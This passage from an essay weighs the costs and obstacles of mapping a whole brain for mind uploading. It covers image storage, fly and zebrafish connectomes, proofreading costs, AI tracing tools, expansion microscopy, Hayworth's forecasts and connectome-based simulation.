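Hayworth preferred ten-nanometre voxels, which would increase the total almost sixfold, to 1,200 exabytes. At the 2023 price, the disks would cost about $13 billion, more than his estimate for the whole upload. Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes per voxel and estimate 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes, which would cost $22 billion to $31 billion at the same price. If the scan took three years, the microscopes would produce more than an exabyte of images a day, even at one byte per voxel.

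Compression could make storage much cheaper. Collins and colleagues cite an algorithm that shrinks EM images by a factor of up to 128 without making it significantly harder for software to separate the neurons. If it worked that well on a whole brain, the disks for ten-nanometre images would cost about $100 million. The computers would have to compress the images as they came off the microscopes, or the project would still need enough disks for the originals.

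The finished map would be far smaller than the images. Nowinski calculates that recording where every neuron branches and where every synapse lies would take between 8.5 and 1,569 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). The low figure is for 1,000 synapses per neuron, with each branch recorded as a straight line. The high figure is for 30,000 synapses per neuron and includes the branches' curves and thickness. At $11 per terabyte, the disks would cost between about $94,000 and $17 million.

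A project could save billions of dollars by deleting the images once software had traced the neurons. But the brain would already have been destroyed, so nobody could then correct a tracing error or, as Hayworth hoped to do, infer the molecular details of synapses from their appearance.

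## What has been mapped since 2012, and what still stands in the way

In 2012 the roundworm's connectome was still the only one finished. Researchers have since mapped the whole nervous systems of adult flies, with more than 100,000 neurons each, and produced a draft map of a young fish's brain. They have not yet mapped a whole mouse brain. According to the September 2026 Google Research post *A connectomics milestone*, the largest brain map to date is of a male fly.

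### Flies, a fish and a piece of mouse cortex

Janelia and its partners used the hot knife and FIB-SEM to make that map and an earlier one of part of a female fly's brain. Hayworth is a co-author of both. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes the earlier map, known as the "hemibrain". The team cut the female's brain into 37 slabs and imaged 13 of them on two microscopes. The hemibrain covers about half of the central brain and contains around 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses. The male fly's map, first released in 2025, has 166,691 neurons, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. Imaging the male's 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue took about 7.6 microscope-years.

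At the same speed, imaging a human brain in ten-nanometre voxels would take about 57 million microscope-years, more than 6,000 times as many as Hayworth's 2018 plan allowed. The fly maps do not test the broad ion beam and multibeam microscopes that the plan needed for speed.

Other groups have used thin sections. FlyWire, the Princeton-based project behind the 2024 map of a female fly's brain, proofread 139,255 neurons. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the map, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published another map of an adult fly's entire central nervous system, as AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) reported.

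The fish is a six-day-old zebrafish with about 140,000 neurons. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes how researchers from Janelia, Harvard and Google recorded its brain activity while it behaved, then sectioned and imaged the same brain. Google Research's *Open datasets* calls the result the first complete connectome for a vertebrate, but the connectome is a draft that people are still correcting.

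Researchers have mapped only pieces of mammalian brains. The MICrONS project recorded neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched images, then imaged the same cubic millimetre in thin sections with a transmission electron microscope. In 1979 Francis Crick said that such a map, showing both the wiring and how the neurons operate, was impossible, according to the Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025). A cubic millimetre is only 0.2% of a mouse brain, and Schons says proofreading of the MICrONS data continues. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033.

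Even a finished map has many gaps. In the male fly map, only 40% of the synaptic connections have a proofread neuron at both ends. Most of the others stop at a small fragment on the receiving side that nobody has attached to a neuron. The software that finds synapses also misses about a fifth of them, and about a fifth of the synapses it reports are false.

Missing synapses hardly matter for many biological questions. If each synapse had an independent 40% chance of being in the map, a connection made of ten synapses would be missing less than 1% of the time, while a connection made of one would be missing 60% of the time. Scheffer and colleagues note that flies strengthen a connection by adding synapses, whereas vertebrates enlarge existing ones. A strong connection in a mammal may therefore depend on fewer synapses, so each missing synapse could remove more of the connection. Uploading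 a mind would probably require a much more complete map than fly biology does, especially if some memories depend on single synapses.

### Why tracing costs more than imaging

After imaging, software divides the images into separate neurons, a step called segmentation. The software makes two kinds of error: splits, which break one neuron into pieces, and merges, which join different neurons. Proofreaders then search for these errors and correct them.

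Reducing false splits tends to increase false merges, and vice versa. With cautious settings, the hemibrain software could follow a fibre for an expected 163 micrometres before an error, and pieces containing a false merge made up 0.25% of the traced length. When Scheffer and colleagues let it join pieces more freely, the expected distance rose to 585 micrometres, but the share with a false merge rose to almost 28%. The longer distance was useful in a fly's brain, which is only a few hundred micrometres across. At one error per 585 micrometres, a fibre running ten centimetres through a human brain would contain roughly 170 errors.

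In 2014 Hayworth hoped that finer images would let software trace neurons without human help. The hemibrain was a fair test, because its eight-nanometre voxels were smaller than the ten-nanometre ones he wanted. Proofreading it still took more than 50 person-years, or about four hours per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year.

The male fly took 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron. Its images had the same resolution as the hemibrain's, so better software probably explains much of the improvement over the hemibrain, although the hemibrain team also had to deal with many neurons cut off at the edges. The zebrafish team, working from images of thin sections, expects to spend about 35 person-years, also half an hour per neuron, so better software seems to have mattered more than finer images.

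Mouse neurons are far larger than fly neurons and have more branches. According to Schons, proofreading a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more and costs about $1,000, while a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes. At $1,000 each, proofreading all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $70 billion.

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, gave a lower estimate in 2023. Schons reports that it put proofreading a mouse connectome at $7 billion to $21 billion and imaging it at $200 million to $300 million. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts the same estimate and includes another $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. Payne, who works on a rival method, says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total,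 but its share calculated from these figures is about 86% to 95%.

Hayworth's estimate of $10 billion for a human brain comes to about 12 cents per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing a neuron at roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, down from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome. Proofreading would have to become almost free for Hayworth's estimate to cover a finished connectome as well as the images.

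Google Research trained PATHFINDER, an AI tracing tool it released in 2025, on thousands of neurons that people had checked. Before joining two fragments, the tool scores how closely the result would resemble a real neuron. Schons says this reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If the saving applied in full to Wellcome's estimate, proofreading a mouse brain would cost between $90 million and $260 million, about as much as imaging it. But a human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so proofreading it would still cost $210 billion to $630 billion.

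Schons reports that many experts expect software to take over proofreading almost entirely in the near term. That seems plausible, given how quickly AI is improving, but the computing would still cost money. Scaling Wellcome's figure of $800 million for aligning and segmenting a mouse brain by volume gives $1.9 trillion for a human one. Payne expects newer methods to make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper. If that saving applied to the whole sum, the cost would still be $19 billion to $190 billion.

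AI will probably speed up the physical work much less. Schons argues that chemistry and physics determine how long many of the steps take, and that dozens of them have to happen in sequence. Better software does not make a stain soak into a brain faster, for example. In Wellcome's plan, instant tracing would save most of the 17 years but none of the five years of imaging. AI can help indirectly, because software that works with coarser images reduces the number of voxels. AI may also help engineers design faster microscopes, but people would still have to build and run them.

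### Expansion microscopy and protein barcodes

Another way to see fine fibres is to make the tissue bigger. Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, uses a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, which swells and stretches the tissue with it. An ordinary light microscope cannot resolve details smaller than about 200 nanometres, but researchers can now expand tissue to 20 times its original width, so 200 nanometres in the expanded tissue corresponds to ten nanometres in the original brain, the resolution Hayworth wanted.

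Expanding tissue 20-fold in each direction multiplies its volume by 8,000, so a mouse brain would take up about four litres and a human brain nearly ten cubic metres. Researchers would almost certainly have to cut a human brain into pieces before expanding it, and then follow its fibres from piece to piece, as Hayworth's method also requires.

Another advantage of light microscopes is colour. Fluorescent dyes can mark receptors and other proteins in the expanded tissue, providing some of the molecular information that EM leaves out.

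E11 Bio, the non-profit for which Payne wrote the roadmap, also uses colour to make tracing easier. In its PRISM method, researchers genetically alter neurons so that each makes a random combination of protein tags. Eighteen tags, each either present or absent, give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations. The combinations work as barcodes, so two fragments with the same one probably belong to the same neuron, even if the software has failed to trace the fibre between them.

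In a mouse brain, an average of about 270 neurons would share each barcode. Sharing a barcode is harmless when the neurons are far apart, but long fibres from distant neurons can run side by side. Payne expects that E11 Bio can develop millions or even billions of combinations.

The results E11 Bio announced in December 2024 came from a pilot study of part of a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The large savings are projections. Payne predicted that light microscopes could match EM for a tenth of the cost, that a mouse connectome would become at least 100 times cheaper, and that one could be ready within five years. To meet that schedule, E11 Bio would have to increase both the number of barcodes and the volume of tissue about tenfold every year.

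Schons also describes a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, less than the essay's other estimate for a mouse. Like Payne's projections, this depends on the new methods working as well on a whole brain as their developers hope.

Barcodes also have a serious drawback for uploading, because neurons have to make them while alive. A person would need gene therapy that reached nearly every neuron before death, which would be too late for anyone whose brain was already in storage. Expansion without barcodes avoids this problem, but software then has to rely mainly on the shapes of the fibres again.

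### How Hayworth's predictions have turned out

Most of Hayworth's predictions are not due yet:

| Prediction | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse connectome observatory | 2024, with funding | apparently not built |
| Memory read from a connectome | early 2020s | prize unclaimed in December 2025 |
| Whole mouse connectome imaged | after memory decoding, no date given | not yet |
| Upload of a mouse | about 2038 | not due |
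| First human connectome imaged | about 2048 | not due |
| First human upload | not before about 2050 | not due |

Hayworth said the observatory would depend on funding, so he could still have been right about the technology even though it hasn't been built. But mouse connectomics has clearly moved more slowly than he hoped.

Memory decoding has more clearly fallen short. The Brain Preservation Foundation and the Carboncopies Foundation offer $100,000 for the first demonstration of reading a non-trivial memory, or another learned function, from a static map of synapses. In its December 2025 newsletter, the Carboncopies Foundation hoped someone would do this within the next few years. The organisers had just given four awards of $25,000 for papers that made progress towards this goal. Researchers at the award event were still debating what should count as a non-trivial memory.

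This delay matters more than the missing observatory. Hayworth's case for scanning depends on the wiring containing a person's memories, and decoding a single memory would test that directly without requiring a whole human brain. He expected this evidence by now, but no one has produced it. The lack of a winner does not refute him, since good maps of suitable circuits are recent.

### From a map to a working brain

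Researchers have begun to build computer simulations from connectomes. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley built one from the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain. It calculated each neuron's firing rate from its inputs, the strengths of their connections, and whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. When the team sent simulated sugar signals to the taste neurons, activity spread through the network in patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Schons says the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. But most of the virtual brain was kept silent so that it would not interfere, and the model did not reproduce flight, learning or interaction with other flies.

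Recent work gives some support to Hayworth's hope that software could infer molecular features directly from EM images. Scheffer and colleagues found that EM images of a fly do not obviously show whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory, yet software can now predict which neurotransmitter a neuron uses. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) describe other early successes in inferring molecular features from these images. But identifying a neurotransmitter is probably much easier than working out exactly how a neuron will respond or how its synapses will change during learning.

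The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, says that no validated working model of any brain exists, even for animals with a few hundred neurons. Computing power is not the main obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of normal speed, but they had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan that could not show individual cells.

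Above all, modellers lack data on how neurons behave. The best recordings of the worm capture about half of its neurons, for a few minutes. The largest recordings in any animal measure about a million neurons 20 times a second, for a total of 20 million measurements a second. Schons calculates that a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion measurements a second, and a human brain 17 trillion. Researchers will therefore have to infer much of a human brain's activity from its structure and molecules, an approach that Schons calls speculative.

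The zebrafish data should help to test this, because they combine wiring and activity from one animal. Jain and Lichtman suggest training AI on such paired data to estimate the properties that a wiring map leaves out. Jain leads Google's connectomics team, so he is partly arguing for his own field, but the suggestion is reasonable because AI is good at finding patterns too complicated for people to work out by hand. The training data must come from experiments on living animals, which will limit how quickly the models improve.

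Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, flies and young zebrafish to find out which biological details matter, while developing cheaper methods for mammals. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish could be ready in three to eight years and would probably cost about $100 million. A convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, though it could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer.

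Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, is close to Hayworth's. But Hayworth was one of the experts Schons consulted, so the two forecasts are not fully independent. Schons is also predicting something easier, because the first emulations would combine data from many individuals, and the human one would not have any particular person's memories or personality. Hayworth wants to copy a specific person. Schons regards that as a further, more speculative step and gives no date for it.
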